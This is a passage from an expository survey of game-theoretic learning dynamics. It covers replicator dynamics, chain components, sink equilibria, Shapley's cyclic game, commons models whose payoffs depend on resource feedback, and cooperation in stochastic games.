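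*The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (Biggar and Shames, 2022) sets out three criteria for a predicted set of outcomes. Convergence means play from almost every starting point should approach the set and then stay there. Existence means every game should have such a set, and computability means there should be an efficient way to find it. The set should also be as small as possible, since a prediction that anything can happen is always correct but uninformative. Nash equilibria exist in every finite game but fall short on convergence and computability.

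### Chain components

Under replicator dynamics, play in Matching Pennies returns exactly to where it started, but chaotic play may only come close. In the 1970s, Charles Conley defined a broader kind of return that covers both cases. A point is chain recurrent if play that starts there can get back with occasional nudges, no matter how small the nudges have to be. Milionis and colleagues compare this to an adversary who manipulates a computer's rounding errors to make play look like a cycle.

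For the exact definition, let φ(x, t) be the point that play reaches after time t if it starts at x. An (ε, T)-chain from x to y is a finite sequence of points

x = x₁, x₂, …, xₙ = y,

with times t₁, t₂, …, all at least T, such that φ(xᵢ, tᵢ) lies within ε of xᵢ₊₁ for every i below n. The minimum time T prevents a chain from consisting of nudges alone. A point is chain recurrent if, for every positive ε and T, some chain leads from it back to itself. Two chain recurrent points belong to the same chain component if such chains lead from each to the other.

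Conley's theorem covers replicator dynamics and any other continuous, deterministic rule of motion on a closed and bounded space. Under any such rule, every path converges to the set of chain recurrent points. Outside that set, some quantity falls steadily along every path, so play can't keep circulating there.

In Hi-lo, where matching pays each player 10 on the first option and 1 on the second, replicator dynamics have rest points at the four pure combinations and at a mixed equilibrium. A tiny nudge can move play permanently away from the mixed equilibrium or a mismatch, but not from either matching outcome. The matching outcomes are *sink* chain components, which means that chains (paths that follow the dynamics but allow tiny nudges) can enter them but not leave. In Matching Pennies, nudges can move play from any closed curve to its neighbours, so chains connect every pair of points.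 The whole strategy space is therefore the only chain component, and the prediction doesn't rule out any outcome.

### The response graph and its sinks

Conley's theorem gives no practical way to find chain components. Papadimitriou and Piliouras suggested approximating them with the much simpler response graph, also called the preference graph. It has one node for each combination of pure actions and an arrow wherever one player gains by switching alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, arrows lead from mutual cooperation to each outcome with a single defector, and from there to mutual defection. In Matching Pennies, the four arrows form a loop.

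A sink equilibrium is a group of nodes in which play can follow the arrows from any node to every other, but can't leave the group. Michel Goemans, Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta introduced the idea in 2005. Mutual defection is a sink equilibrium with a single node, while the sink in Matching Pennies is the whole loop. Every finite graph has at least one sink equilibrium.

The graph records which action each player prefers but not by how much, so small changes to the payoffs don't alter it unless a player was indifferent between two actions. The graph is therefore a robust guide to where learning ends up if the order of the payoffs is enough to determine that. Much of the later research is about when this condition holds.

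### Shapley's three-by-three game

Lloyd Shapley published the classic example in 1964. Two players each choose A, B or C. The row player earns 1 if the choices match. The column player earns 1 if it plays B against A, C against B or A against C.

| | Column A | Column B | Column C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row B** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row C** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

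Suppose both start at A. Column gains by moving to B, Row gains by following, Column moves on to C, and so on. With Row's choice written first, the path is

(A, A) → (A, B) → (B, B) → (B, C) → (C, C) → (C, A) → (A, A).

At each of these six nodes, one player earns 1 and cannot gain by switching. The other player has exactly one improving switch, which is the next step of the cycle, so no arrow leads out of the cycle. At the remaining three nodes both players earn 0, and any switch that earns either of them 1 leads onto the cycle. The six-step cycle is therefore the only sink.

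These arrows show only strict gains. Biggar and Shames also draw arrows in both directions where a player is indifferent. At (A, A), for example, Column earns 0 from either A or C. Lowering both players' payoffs from 0 to −0.1 at the three nodes outside the cycle removes these ties, and Biggar and Shames's results then apply with the cycle as the only sink.

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability one third, and each has an expected payoff of 1/3. Row earns 1 at three of the cycle's six nodes and Column earns 1 at the other three, so if the players spent equal time at each node, each would average 1/2. They would do better because the cycle excludes the nodes where both earn nothing.

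Actual learners divide their time unequally. Under fictitious play, Row chooses whichever action Column has used most so far. When Row moves from A to B, Column has used A and B equally often, and C trails both by the length of the last stay at (A, A). Column keeps using B throughout the stay at (B, B), so C falls further behind B. When Column finally switches to C, Row does not follow until Column has used C as often as B, so the stay at (B, C) lasts as long as those at (A, A) and (B, B) together.

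The same pattern holds at every step, so if each stay is eventually r times as long as the one before, then r³ = r² + 1, which gives r ≈ 1.47. A complete lap takes about ten times as long as the previous lap. Neither player's average payoff settles. In the long run, each average swings between about 0.41 and 0.59, which is always above the equilibrium payoff of 1/3.

*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) uses the growth of the laps as part of a general test for whether a cycle is stable. For each arrow in a proposed cycle, a matrix describes how the players' accumulated scores change before the next switch. The product of these matrices describes a full lap, and the cycle can be stable only if the product's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which laps eventually lengthen, exceeds 1. This eigenvalue is about 9.9 in Shapley's game but exactly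 1 in Matching Pennies, so no single path in Matching Pennies attracts its neighbours. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a cycle is stable under replicator dynamics if and only if it is stable under a continuous form of fictitious play, so this part of the prediction is the same for both rules.

### How much the graph determines

Biggar and Shames proved that sink chain components always exist under replicator dynamics, and that each contains at least one sink equilibrium. Each component also contains every mixed combination that gives positive probability only to nodes in that sink equilibrium. For Shapley's cycle, these combinations form the six edges along which one player mixes two neighbouring actions while the other plays only one.

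In some games, the sink and the chain component match exactly. If the sink's nodes are all the combinations of a subset of each player's actions, the chain component is the smaller game that those actions form. In a potential game without ties, the sink chain components are the pure Nash equilibria. A two-player zero-sum game without ties has exactly one sink chain component.

Biggar and Shames conjectured that sink equilibria and sink chain components always correspond one to one. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, showed that they do not. One of their counterexamples contains a small game in which three players choose 0 or 1, and all earn 1 if an odd number of them choose 1 and nothing otherwise. From (0, 0, 0), any single switch gives everyone 1, and then nobody wants to move again. No path of arrows leads to (1, 1, 1). But suppose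 all three learn at once and each chooses 1 with probability w. Replicator dynamics then give

w′ = w(1 − w)(1 − 2w)².

Between 0 and 1 this is positive except at w = 1/2, where it is zero. Play that starts near 0 rises towards 1/2, and a slight nudge past that point lets it continue to 1. In the full counterexample, two of the players have a third action, with payoffs that place (0, 0, 0) in one sink equilibrium and (1, 1, 1) in another. The graph shows these as two separate final outcomes, but any attractor (a set that nearby play approaches and then stays in) that contains the first must also contain the second. This connection is missing from the graph because each arrow represents a move by only one player.

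The size of the payoffs can matter too. *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) presents four games that have the same response graph and differ in a single payoff, yet play converges to different parts of the strategy space. It also constructs a game with three players and two actions each in which play can start arbitrarily close to the sink and still drift away under a broad family of no-regret rules that includes replicator dynamics.

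They offer a partial repair that uses the payoffs. Under replicator dynamics, the probability z of any pure combination α changes at the rate

z′ = z Σᵢ [uᵢ(αᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x)],

where x is the current mixed combination and x₋ᵢ is the part of it that belongs to everyone except player i. The sum adds up what each player would gain by switching alone to its part of α. Now take every node in a sink and every combination outside it. If this sum is never positive, and the game has no ties, then the sink attracts nearby play. Shapley's cycle passes the test once the ties are gone. At (A, A), for example, a move towards (C, B) would cost Row 1 and gain Column 1, for a sum of zero. The test is sufficient but not necessary, since some stable sets fail it.

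Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) prove that a sink equilibrium consisting of a single cycle always gives an attractor of replicator dynamics, so in this case the graph is enough and the sizes of the gains along the cycle don't matter.

### Forecasting which outcome is likely

A game with several sinks still leaves the analyst with several possible outcomes. Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024), in *Swim till You Sink*, propose to treat a game as a map from a distribution over starting points to a distribution over sink equilibria. If play starts at a pure combination, they model it as a random walk along the arrows, in which the chance of each switch is proportional to the gain from it. If pᵢⱼ is the chance of moving from node i to node j, then the chance hᵢ of ending in a given sink satisfies

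hᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼhⱼ,

with hᵢ = 1 inside that sink and 0 inside any other.

In hi-lo, for example, when the players choose different options, one can gain 10 by switching to the first option and the other can gain 1 by switching to the second. The walk therefore reaches the better outcome with probability 10/11. If all four combinations are equally likely at the start, the overall probability of the better outcome is (1 + 0 + 10/11 + 10/11)/4, or about 70%. A Nash analysis lists both outcomes but doesn't give their probabilities.

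Ties complicate the calculation because an indifferent player changes actions far more slowly than one who gains by switching. Hakim and colleagues give moves between tied actions a vanishingly small probability. Their algorithm finds groups of nodes that play can leave only through a tie, works out where play would eventually go, and replaces each group with a single node. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of arrows. In one of their examples, a pure Nash equilibrium lies outside every sink because play eventually leaves it through a tie.

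For mixed starting points, they generated random games with 2 to 12 players and 2 to 12 actions, drew starting points, and simulated a noisy version of replicator dynamics many times from each. For reasonably large games, they could run enough simulations on a laptop to bring the estimated distribution within 1% of its final value. This shows that the sampling had settled, but it doesn't show that real learners would end up in the same places. The random walk also has the same weakness as the graph, since it treats two sinks as separate even when learners who move simultaneously could drift from one to the other.

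### Disc games and the motion inside a set

A sink that fills the whole strategy space says nothing about how play moves within it. For one class of games, Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, provide that missing description. They study symmetric two-player zero-sum games and rewrite each one as a sum of simpler disc games. In a disc game, every strategy is a point in the plane, and the payoff of (a, b) against (c, d) is

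ad − bc.

Rock-paper-scissors is a single disc game with the three actions evenly spaced on a circle around the origin. Each action beats the next one anticlockwise and loses to the other. A contest of pure skill fits the same formula, with the players on a straight line to one side of the origin. If a player with skill s is at (s, 1), the payoff against a player with skill t is s − t, so the better player always wins.

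Under replicator dynamics, the population's average position circles the origin in rock-paper-scissors, while in the skill contest it moves along the line until only the most skilled type remains. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues derive a geometric test that separates games with recurrent play from those in which play converges. In these two examples, the difference is whether the strategies surround the origin.

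More complicated games need several discs, and replicator dynamics then become a system of linked oscillators. When a limited number of discs reproduces the game exactly, a limited number of equations describes the whole population, however many types it contains. The method does not cover Shapley's game, which is not zero-sum.

### Objections

Neither version of the proposal meets all three criteria. Under replicator dynamics, sink chain components exist and satisfy Biggar and Shames's convergence requirement, but no known method finds them efficiently in every game. Sink equilibria always exist and are quick to find from a full payoff table, but they only sometimes predict where learning ends up, and the table becomes enormous as players are added. Hakim and colleagues note that finding sinks is PSPACE-complete for graphical games, a compact format in which each player's payoff depends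 on only a few neighbours. Computer scientists do not expect fast algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems.

The predicted set can also be too large to be useful. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) describe a game in which one player has two actions and the other has three, one of them dominated. Replicator dynamics eliminate the dominated action from every starting point that uses all the actions. Yet the game's preference graph is strongly connected, so the only attractor is the whole strategy space, including the dominated action. The smaller set without that action does not qualify because the formal definition of an attractor also counts starting points on the boundary, where some actions are missing. Biggar and Shames's survey *Preference graphs* (2025) lists dominated strategies among the limitations of sink equilibria, but suggests that this one may be fixable because the graph also shows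 which strategies are dominated.

A deeper objection is that the long-run outcome depends on more than the game. An analyst who doesn't know the learning rule can't predict, for example, whether play in Matching Pennies will cycle forever or approach the Nash equilibrium, as it does under optimistic multiplicative weights. Even when the rule is known, the forecast may depend on the starting point. In Hi-lo, the 70% chance of the better outcome came from assuming that all four combinations were equally likely at the start. If both players begin with the second option, the random walk never leaves the worse outcome.

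The prediction also cannot serve as advice to players, because players on Shapley's cycle, unlike those at a Nash equilibrium, can gain by unilaterally changing strategy. If Column knows that Row is using fictitious play, it can calculate Row's next action and always choose the one after it, earning 1 in every round instead of an average of about 0.5. The cycle lasts only while both players keep following their learning rules.

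Supporters of the proposal can accept this, because they want to describe what learners do rather than recommend a strategy. The description can matter to people who design or regulate the game. Robert Kleinberg and others showed in 2011 that, in a family of three-player games, replicator dynamics approach a six-step cycle on which payoffs can be arbitrarily higher than at the Nash equilibrium. A regulator who judged a market with these dynamics by its equilibrium would greatly underestimate how well the participants were doing.

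## Shared resources that change the payoffs as players use them

The cycles in Matching Pennies and Shapley's game arise with fixed payoffs, but in a shared fishery this year's catch affects next year's payoffs. A tragedy of the commons occurs when people who share a resource each find it worthwhile to overuse it, and so end up worse off than if they had all held back. Garrett Hardin made the phrase famous in 1968 with the example of herders who overgraze a common pasture.

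Game theorists often model the commons as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which everyone defects. *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) added a feedback loop in which the players' actions change the resource and the resource changes their payoffs.

### A payoff matrix that depends on the resource

In their model, x is the share of a large population that cooperates by helping to restore the resource, and n is the state of the resource, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full). One payoff matrix, A₀, applies when the resource is depleted and another, A₁, when it is full. In between, the payoffs are a weighted mix of the two:

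A(n) = (1 − n)A₀ + nA₁.

In the simplest example, A₁, the payoff matrix when the resource is full, is the Prisoner's Dilemma with its usual payoffs. A cooperator gets 3 against another cooperator and 0 against a defector, while a defector gets 5 and 1. A₀, the matrix when the resource is depleted, has the same two rows in the opposite order, so a cooperator gets 5 and 1 and a defector gets 3 and 0.

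| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5 − 2n | 1 − n |
| **Defect** | 3 + 2n | n |

Cooperating earns 2 − 4n more than defecting against a cooperator, and 1 − 2n more against a defector. Since a player meets a cooperator with probability x, the overall advantage of cooperation is

x(2 − 4n) + (1 − x)(1 − 2n) = (1 − 2n)(1 + x).

Cooperation therefore pays more when the resource is less than half full, and defection pays more when it is over half full.

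The share of cooperators follows replicator dynamics. Suppose each cooperator restores the resource twice as fast as each defector degrades it. The net effect is 2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1, which gives the equations

x′ = x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n)

n′ = e n(1 − n)(3x − 1).

The factor n(1 − n) keeps the resource between 0 and 1, and e is its speed relative to that of the players' strategies.

### Why cooperation keeps coming back

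Both rates of change are zero at x = 1/3 and n = 1/2. The resource holds steady when a third of the population cooperates, and both actions have the same payoff when the resource is half full. From any other starting point with both actions in use and the resource neither empty nor full, the system circles this rest point. When the resource is more than half full, defection spreads and the resource eventually starts to shrink. Once it falls below half, cooperation has the higher payoff and spreads, and the resource recovers until defection has the higher payoff again.

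The length of a small cycle follows from the equations. Let u = x − 1/3 and v = n − 1/2. Close to the rest point,

u′ = −(16/27)v and v′ = (3e/4)u,

so u″ = −(4e/9)u. This is the equation of a simple pendulum with small swings, and its period is 2π/√(4e/9) = 3π/√e. At e = 1 a cycle lasts about 9.4 time units. With a resource that responds a hundred times more slowly, it lasts about 94.

Larger cycles also repeat exactly, because Weitz and colleagues found a quantity that never changes along a path. At e = 1 it is equivalent to

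x(1 − x)n(1 − n)/(1 + x)².

If half the population cooperates and the resource is half full at the start, this equals 1/36. The share of cooperators then swings between 20% and 50% forever, while the resource swings between one third and two thirds full. Over a complete cycle, x averages 1/3 and n averages 1/2. As in Matching Pennies, these averages equal the values at a rest point that the players never reach.

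In the fixed Prisoner's Dilemma, n stays at 1 and cooperation dies out. In the changing game, an analyst who measured the payoffs while the resource was full would predict universal defection, and one who measured them while it was depleted would predict universal cooperation. Both would correctly identify the current direction of change but mispredict the outcome.

The symmetric payoffs simplify the algebra, but they are an odd description of a commons, since mutual cooperation yields 5 when the resource is depleted and only 3 when it is full. The perfectly repeating cycles also depend on the symmetry. Weitz and colleagues therefore went on to study unequal payoffs.

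### The oscillating tragedy and the other outcomes

R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection, T from defecting against a cooperator and S from cooperating against a defector. The subscript 0 marks a depleted resource and 1 a full one. In *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020) named four incentives that help explain what happens: to lead or follow a "gold rush", and to lead or follow an "environmental movement". A gold rush is a shift to defection when the resource is full, and an environmental movement is a shift to cooperation when it is depleted. A leader is the first to switch, and a follower is the last.

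| Incentive | Gain from switching | Symmetric example |
|---|---|---|
| Lead a gold rush | T₁ − R₁ | 2 |
| Follow a gold rush | P₁ − S₁ | 1 |
| Lead an environmental movement | S₀ − P₀ | 1 |
| Follow an environmental movement | R₀ − T₀ | 2 |

Weitz and colleagues proved that when all four incentives are positive, play spirals away from the rest point if the product of the two incentives to follow exceeds the product of the two incentives to lead. In the symmetric example both products equal 2, so the cycles neither grow nor shrink. Raising R₀ from 5 to 6 increases the product of the incentives to follow to 3, and the cycles grow. Lowering R₀ to 4.5 reduces that product to 1.5, and play spirals in to a steady state.

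When players have strong incentives to follow others who switch strategies, each switch increases the next player's gain from switching, so the population overshoots. The swings keep growing until the system passes close to four extremes in turn: cooperators with a full resource, defectors with a full resource, defectors with a depleted one, and cooperators with a depleted one. It stays near each extreme longer than it stayed near the previous one, as in Shapley's game under fictitious play. Weitz and colleagues call this cycle, in which the resource always recovers and then collapses again, an oscillating tragedy of the commons.

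Different incentives in the depleted state can lead to other outcomes. The table below covers only cases where defection pays more when the resource is full.

| Incentives when the resource is depleted | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Defection always pays more | Everyone defects and the resource runs out |
| Players gain by doing what most others do | Everyone defects and the resource runs out |
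| Players gain by doing what few others do | The resource runs out although some still cooperate, or it settles at an intermediate level |
| Cooperation always pays more | The resource settles at an intermediate level, or the tragedy oscillates |

Averting the tragedy therefore requires S₀ to be greater than P₀, so that a player in a depleted environment does better by cooperating even when everyone else defects. Cooperation by the majority isn't enough. In one simulation by Weitz and colleagues, restoring the resource requires about 83% of players to cooperate, but the incentives in the depleted state support only 75%, so the resource runs out. When they raised S₀ from 4 to 9, the incentives supported 89%, and the resource recovered to an intermediate level. The share of cooperators settled at 83% because defection becomes more attractive as the resource recovers.

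### When a resource has its own dynamics

Weitz and colleagues found that the relative speed e affects the timing of the cycles but not whether they persist. Tilman and colleagues found that speed can determine whether cycles occur. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about what happens to the resource when the players' behaviour stays the same.

In the Weitz model, the direction of change depends only on the share of cooperators. With 40% cooperators the resource eventually fills up completely, and with 30% it eventually runs out. Real resources often settle in between. A fish stock under moderate fishing shrinks until its natural growth balances the catch, and a pollutant builds up until its natural decay balances new emissions. Tilman and colleagues modelled both cases. They rescaled the resource so that n = 0 is the level it would settle at if everyone used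 the high-impact strategy, and n = 1 the level if everyone used the low-impact one. A fishery at n = 0 may therefore still contain fish. For a pollutant with a decay rate of 1, the equation becomes

n′ = e(x − n),

where x is now the share of players who use the low-impact strategy. If x stays at 0.4, n settles at 0.4. The equation for a renewable resource has an extra positive factor but gives the same kinds of outcome.

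The −n term corrects disturbances to the resource. Let g be the payoff advantage of the low-impact strategy. Near a rest point around which play can cycle, swings grow or shrink according to the sign of

x(1 − x) ∂g/∂x + ∂n′/∂n.

The first term measures the bandwagon effect, and the second measures how the resource responds to its own level. In the Weitz model the second term is zero at the rest point, because at x = 1/3 the resource doesn't change, whatever its level. Only the bandwagon effect remains, so e can't change the result. In the Tilman model the second term is −e, so a resource that changes fast enough damps any bandwagon effect.

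The payoffs with R₀ = 6 show the difference. The advantage of the low-impact strategy is then

g = 1 + 2x − n(2 + 3x).

In the Weitz model the bandwagon term is (2/9)(1/3), or about 0.074, so the swings grow at every speed. In the Tilman model the rest point moves to x = n = 1/√3, or about 0.577. The bandwagon term there is about 0.065, so swings die out if e is above that value and grow if e is below it. When Tilman and colleagues simulated these same incentives, play approached a steady state when the resource changed quickly and a limit cycle when it changed slowly.

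If the resource reacts quickly, overuse cuts the payoff from defecting before many others have started to defect, but if it reacts slowly, the bandwagon effect has time to push the population past the rest point. With the original symmetric payoffs, the Tilman model has no bandwagon effect at the rest point, so it has no persistent cycles, however fast the resource reacts. At e = 1, small swings shrink to about 1% of their original size in one cycle.

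Tilman and colleagues also explained the earlier result as a special case. They imagined a resource with many parts, such as individual fish, each of which changes state when the share of one strategy passes a threshold. If every part has exactly the same threshold, the resource follows the Weitz equation. If the thresholds differ at all, the resource partly corrects itself and speed matters again. Speed is therefore irrelevant only when the thresholds are identical, which is unlikely in nature.

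A slower resource doesn't always lead to cycles. In one of their examples, followers have an incentive to join a gold rush but nobody has an incentive to lead one. With a fast resource, the population ends up either with a stable mix of strategies or with only the low-impact strategy, depending on where it starts. At intermediate speeds, cycles replace the stable mix. At very low speeds, the cycles disappear, and every population that starts out mixed ends up using only the low-impact strategy.

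The same analysis casts doubt on a familiar story about fishing, in which boats overfish until the stock collapses, then hold back until it recovers. Suppose each boat's profit is its catch times a fixed price, minus a cost proportional to its effort. The extra profit from fishing harder then depends on the size of the stock but not directly on how many other boats fish hard, so leaders and followers gain equally. There is no bandwagon, and the fishery settles down however quickly the boats adjust. Tilman and colleagues also found no cycles when they let the price fall as the catch rose, but they did find them when they assumed that crews using a common method learn from one another and become more efficient.

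### Late and noisy information

The models so far assume that players respond to the true state of the resource. Paarporn, Eksin and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal control policies for evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback*, had them respond to public opinion about it instead. Opinion o follows the truth with a delay:

o′ = −γ(o − n),

where a smaller γ means a longer lag. In the Weitz model, the lag widens the swings and can turn a steady state into an oscillating tragedy. While the resource recovers, people still think it is scarce and keep switching to cooperation. While it declines, they still think it is plentiful and keep switching to defection.

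They also used an algorithm to search for the best way to adjust the payoff from mutual cooperation in the depleted state. Without intervention, the resource would have settled at about 37% of its maximum. The best policy they found withdrew support for cooperation near each peak and soon restored it, which made the resource swing widely. This result partly reflects their choice to maximize the total of n² over time. By that measure, a resource that is full half the time and empty the other half scores twice as much as one that is always half full.

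Random errors have a different effect from delays. *Bayesian eco-evolutionary game dynamics* (Patra, Bairagya and Chakraborty, 2025) gives each player a noisy reading of the resource. A player treats the resource as full if the reading exceeds a threshold c, and as depleted otherwise. Players don't know what others have perceived, so this is a Bayesian game, in which players have private information and form beliefs about what others know. In every stable outcome, players harvest heavily when they think the resource is full and lightly when they think it is depleted.

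Let ω(n) be the probability that a player thinks a resource at level n is depleted. This is also the share of light harvesters once the population has adopted that rule. If light harvesters restore the resource θ times as fast as heavy harvesters degrade it, then

n′ = e n(1 − n)[(1 + θ)ω(n) − 1].

Since ω(n) falls as n rises, the resource runs out, fills up or settles at the level where ω(n) = 1/(1 + θ). Under this equation, its direction of change depends only on its current level, so it can't cycle. In the Weitz model, strategies take time to spread, so the resource can pass through the same level while rising and while falling.

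More noise can make the resource fill up or run out, depending on the players' threshold c. The noise level is the standard deviation of the readings before they are restricted to lie between 0 and 1. When θ = 2, the resource holds steady if a third of the players harvest lightly. With c = 0.5, the resource settles at about 0.59 when the noise level is 0.2. At a noise level of 0.6 it fills up, because more than a third of players think even a full resource is depleted. With c = 0.2, the resource settles at about 0.25 at the lower noise level but runs out at the higher one, because too few players notice that the resource is scarce. As noise increases, players' choices depend less on the resource's actual state and more on how cautious their threshold makes them.

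Patra and colleagues say their result suggests that controlling information could protect a commons. This would be risky in practice, because whoever added the noise would need to know both the players' threshold and θ. Everyone in the model also gets equally accurate readings, but in a real fishery some crews may have sonar and others may not.

### Players who remember their partners

In the Weitz model, players don't condition their actions on what a partner did before. Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games*, combined a changing resource with repeated play. Each player cooperates with probability p if its partner cooperated in the previous round, and with probability q if its partner defected. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action, is p = 1 and q = 0. The whole population starts with the same p and q. Occasional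 mutants have slightly different values and take over if they earn more. The resource follows

n′ = e n(1 − n)(p + q − 1).

In the model's donation game, a cooperator gives up k to provide its partner with a benefit b, which is larger when the resource is fuller. Selection raises both p and q when p − q > k/b, and lowers both when p − q is smaller. This is because cooperating makes the partner p − q more likely to cooperate in the next round, and the expected gain from that, b(p − q), must exceed k.

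Suppose k = 1, and b rises from 2 when the resource is depleted to 4 when it is full. The threshold for p − q then falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A population that starts with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2 is above the threshold at every resource level. It moves to p = 1 and q ≈ 0.22, a generous form of tit-for-tat that sometimes forgives defection, and the resource fills. A population that starts with p = 0.5 and q = 0.3 is initially below the threshold at every resource level. Its cooperation declines and the resource runs out.

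Defection is dominant in the one-shot donation game at every resource level, and under that condition the Weitz model always ends in collapse. Memory can prevent the collapse, but only from some starting points, much as the folk theorem allows cooperation without guaranteeing it. When p = q, players ignore their partners' behaviour and the model reduces to that of Weitz and colleagues. With some other payoffs, strategies and the resource settle into a stable cycle. Mandal and colleagues found that the relative speed of the resource did not change the kinds of outcome, which fits the explanation above, since their resource doesn't correct itself either.

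The model requires partners to interact many times before the resource changes much. Mandal and colleagues say this requirement is reasonable because average payoffs come within 5% of their long-run values in fewer than ten rounds. It would be less reasonable for fishing crews who meet once a season, since the stock could change a lot in ten seasons.

### The feedback is assumed, not measured

The main weakness of this research is that the modellers chose the equations linking behaviour to the resource instead of estimating them from data. Weitz and colleagues, Tilman and colleagues, and Patra and colleagues supported their results with proofs and simulations but did not fit their feedback functions to a real resource. Their choice of equations matters because small differences between plausible ones can change the prediction. With the same payoffs, a commons may oscillate however fast the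 resource changes relative to behaviour, or settle down at most relative speeds, depending on whether the resource corrects itself.

Replicator dynamics describe players who imitate others in proportion to the difference in payoffs. *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2022) finds that other forms of imitation can produce limit cycles. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) also finds oscillation when conditions vary from place to place, so the oscillation does not depend on everyone sharing one uniform resource.

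Tilman and colleagues applied their model to competition between grasses and legumes, the latter of which add nitrogen to the soil. They argued that an established species usually spreads more easily than a new one invades, so followers have the advantage and cycles are possible if soil nitrogen changes slowly. This reasoning is plausible, but it shows only which incentives are likely to be larger. To predict whether a particular meadow would cycle, a researcher would have to measure the size of each incentive and how quickly soil nitrogen responds.

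For a fishery, the most useful test would be to hold the amount of fishing steady for several years. If the stock settled at a new level, the Tilman model would be a better starting point than the Weitz model. Researchers would also need to check how far ahead the crews plan. In all these models, players respond to payoffs at the current resource level and ignore how their own actions will change it. That is sensible for one small boat among thousands, because its catch barely affects the stock. But if two large companies take most of the catch, each has reason to consider how its fishing will affect next year's stock.

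## Games with several states and agents that plan ahead

A stochastic game can describe large fishing companies that plan for next year's fish stock. The game has several states, such as a healthy stock and a collapsed one, and the players' actions determine both their current payoffs and the probability of each next state.

### Shapley's model

Shapley (1953) defined the stochastic game, which Solan and Vieille (2015) describe as the first general dynamic model of a game. In each state s, the players choose a joint action a. Player i receives a payoff uᵢ(s, a), and the game moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and actions.

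Shapley studied two-player zero-sum games in which every step has some chance of ending the game, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game*. This chance keeps the total payoff finite, as a discount factor would. He showed that both players have optimal stationary strategies, which depend only on the current state. A. M. Fink later showed that equilibria in such strategies also exist in games with more players and any payoffs (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022, *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*).

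The definition uses the value of a state, which is the discounted total that a player expects from that state onwards:

Vᵢ(s) = E[uᵢ(s, a) + δVᵢ(s′)].

In a Markov perfect equilibrium, every player uses a stationary strategy, which depends only on the current state, and no player can raise its value in any state by changing only its own strategy. This rules out the threat of permanent defection used in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player must remember an earlier round to carry it out. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one state, so stationary players have nothing to react to and always defect. In a game with several states, a change of state can serve as the punishment instead.

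### Cooperation without a memory of who defected

Suppose two players face this Prisoner's Dilemma whenever they are in a good state.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both cooperate, they stay in the good state. If either defects, they have a 50% chance of moving to a bad state. In the bad state, both earn 0 whatever they do, and at each step they have a 10% chance of returning to the good state.

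Let V be the value of the good state when both players always cooperate there, and W the value of the bad state. Then

V = 2 + δV, so V = 2/(1 − δ)

W = δ(0.1V + 0.9W), so W = 0.1δV/(1 − 0.9δ).

Subtracting one from the other gives V − W = 2/(1 − 0.9δ). A player who defects once gains 1 immediately. Half the time, that player then starts the next step in the bad state and loses V − W. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if 0.5δ(V − W) ≥ 1, which simplifies to

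δ/(1 − 0.9δ) ≥ 1,

or δ ≥ 1/1.9, about 0.53. Checking a single defection is enough. The other player's strategy depends only on the state, so if defecting once doesn't pay, no longer series of defections does either.

At δ = 0.9, the good state is worth 20 and the bad state about 9.5. Defecting once is worth 3 + 0.9(0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 9.5), or about 16.3, so cooperation is clearly better. If the players always stayed in the good state and punished defection permanently, cooperation would require δ to be at least 0.5. The risk of a temporary collapse deters defection almost as well, without anyone having to identify the defector.

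The deterrent depends on slow recovery. If the chance of leaving the bad state is r, the same calculation gives δ ≥ 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.67. If the bad state always ends after one step (r = 1), players who discount the future at all will defect.

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. If one player always defects, the other can't make a collapse less likely by cooperating, and earns 1 less at each step in the good state by doing so. At δ = 0.9, two players who start in the good state and always defect there earn about 3 each, compared with 20 from cooperating.

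### Evolution when cooperation improves the next game

In *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues (2018) tested whether a population could come to cooperate through imitation. In their main two-player model, a player who cooperates loses 1 unit of payoff and gives the partner 2 units in game 1 or 1.2 units in game 2. The pair plays game 1 in the next round only if both have just cooperated. A strategy can depend on the current game and on what both players did in the previous round.

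Hilbe and colleagues simulated 100 players, each of whom played everyone else. A randomly chosen player then compared payoffs with another and was more likely to copy the other's strategy if that strategy had earned more. Occasionally, a player tried a new strategy at random. On average over 100 simulations, the population moved quickly towards full cooperation. When they kept all the players in game 1, or all in game 2, cooperation stayed low.

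Most of the cooperation came from a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players chose the same action in the previous round and defects otherwise. If one player defects once, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. The table compares a player's total payoff from three rounds of cooperation with the total if that player defects in the first round.

| | Cooperate throughout | Defect once |
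|---|---|---|
| Game 1 only | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Game 2 only | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Game depends on the last round | 3.0 | 2.2 |

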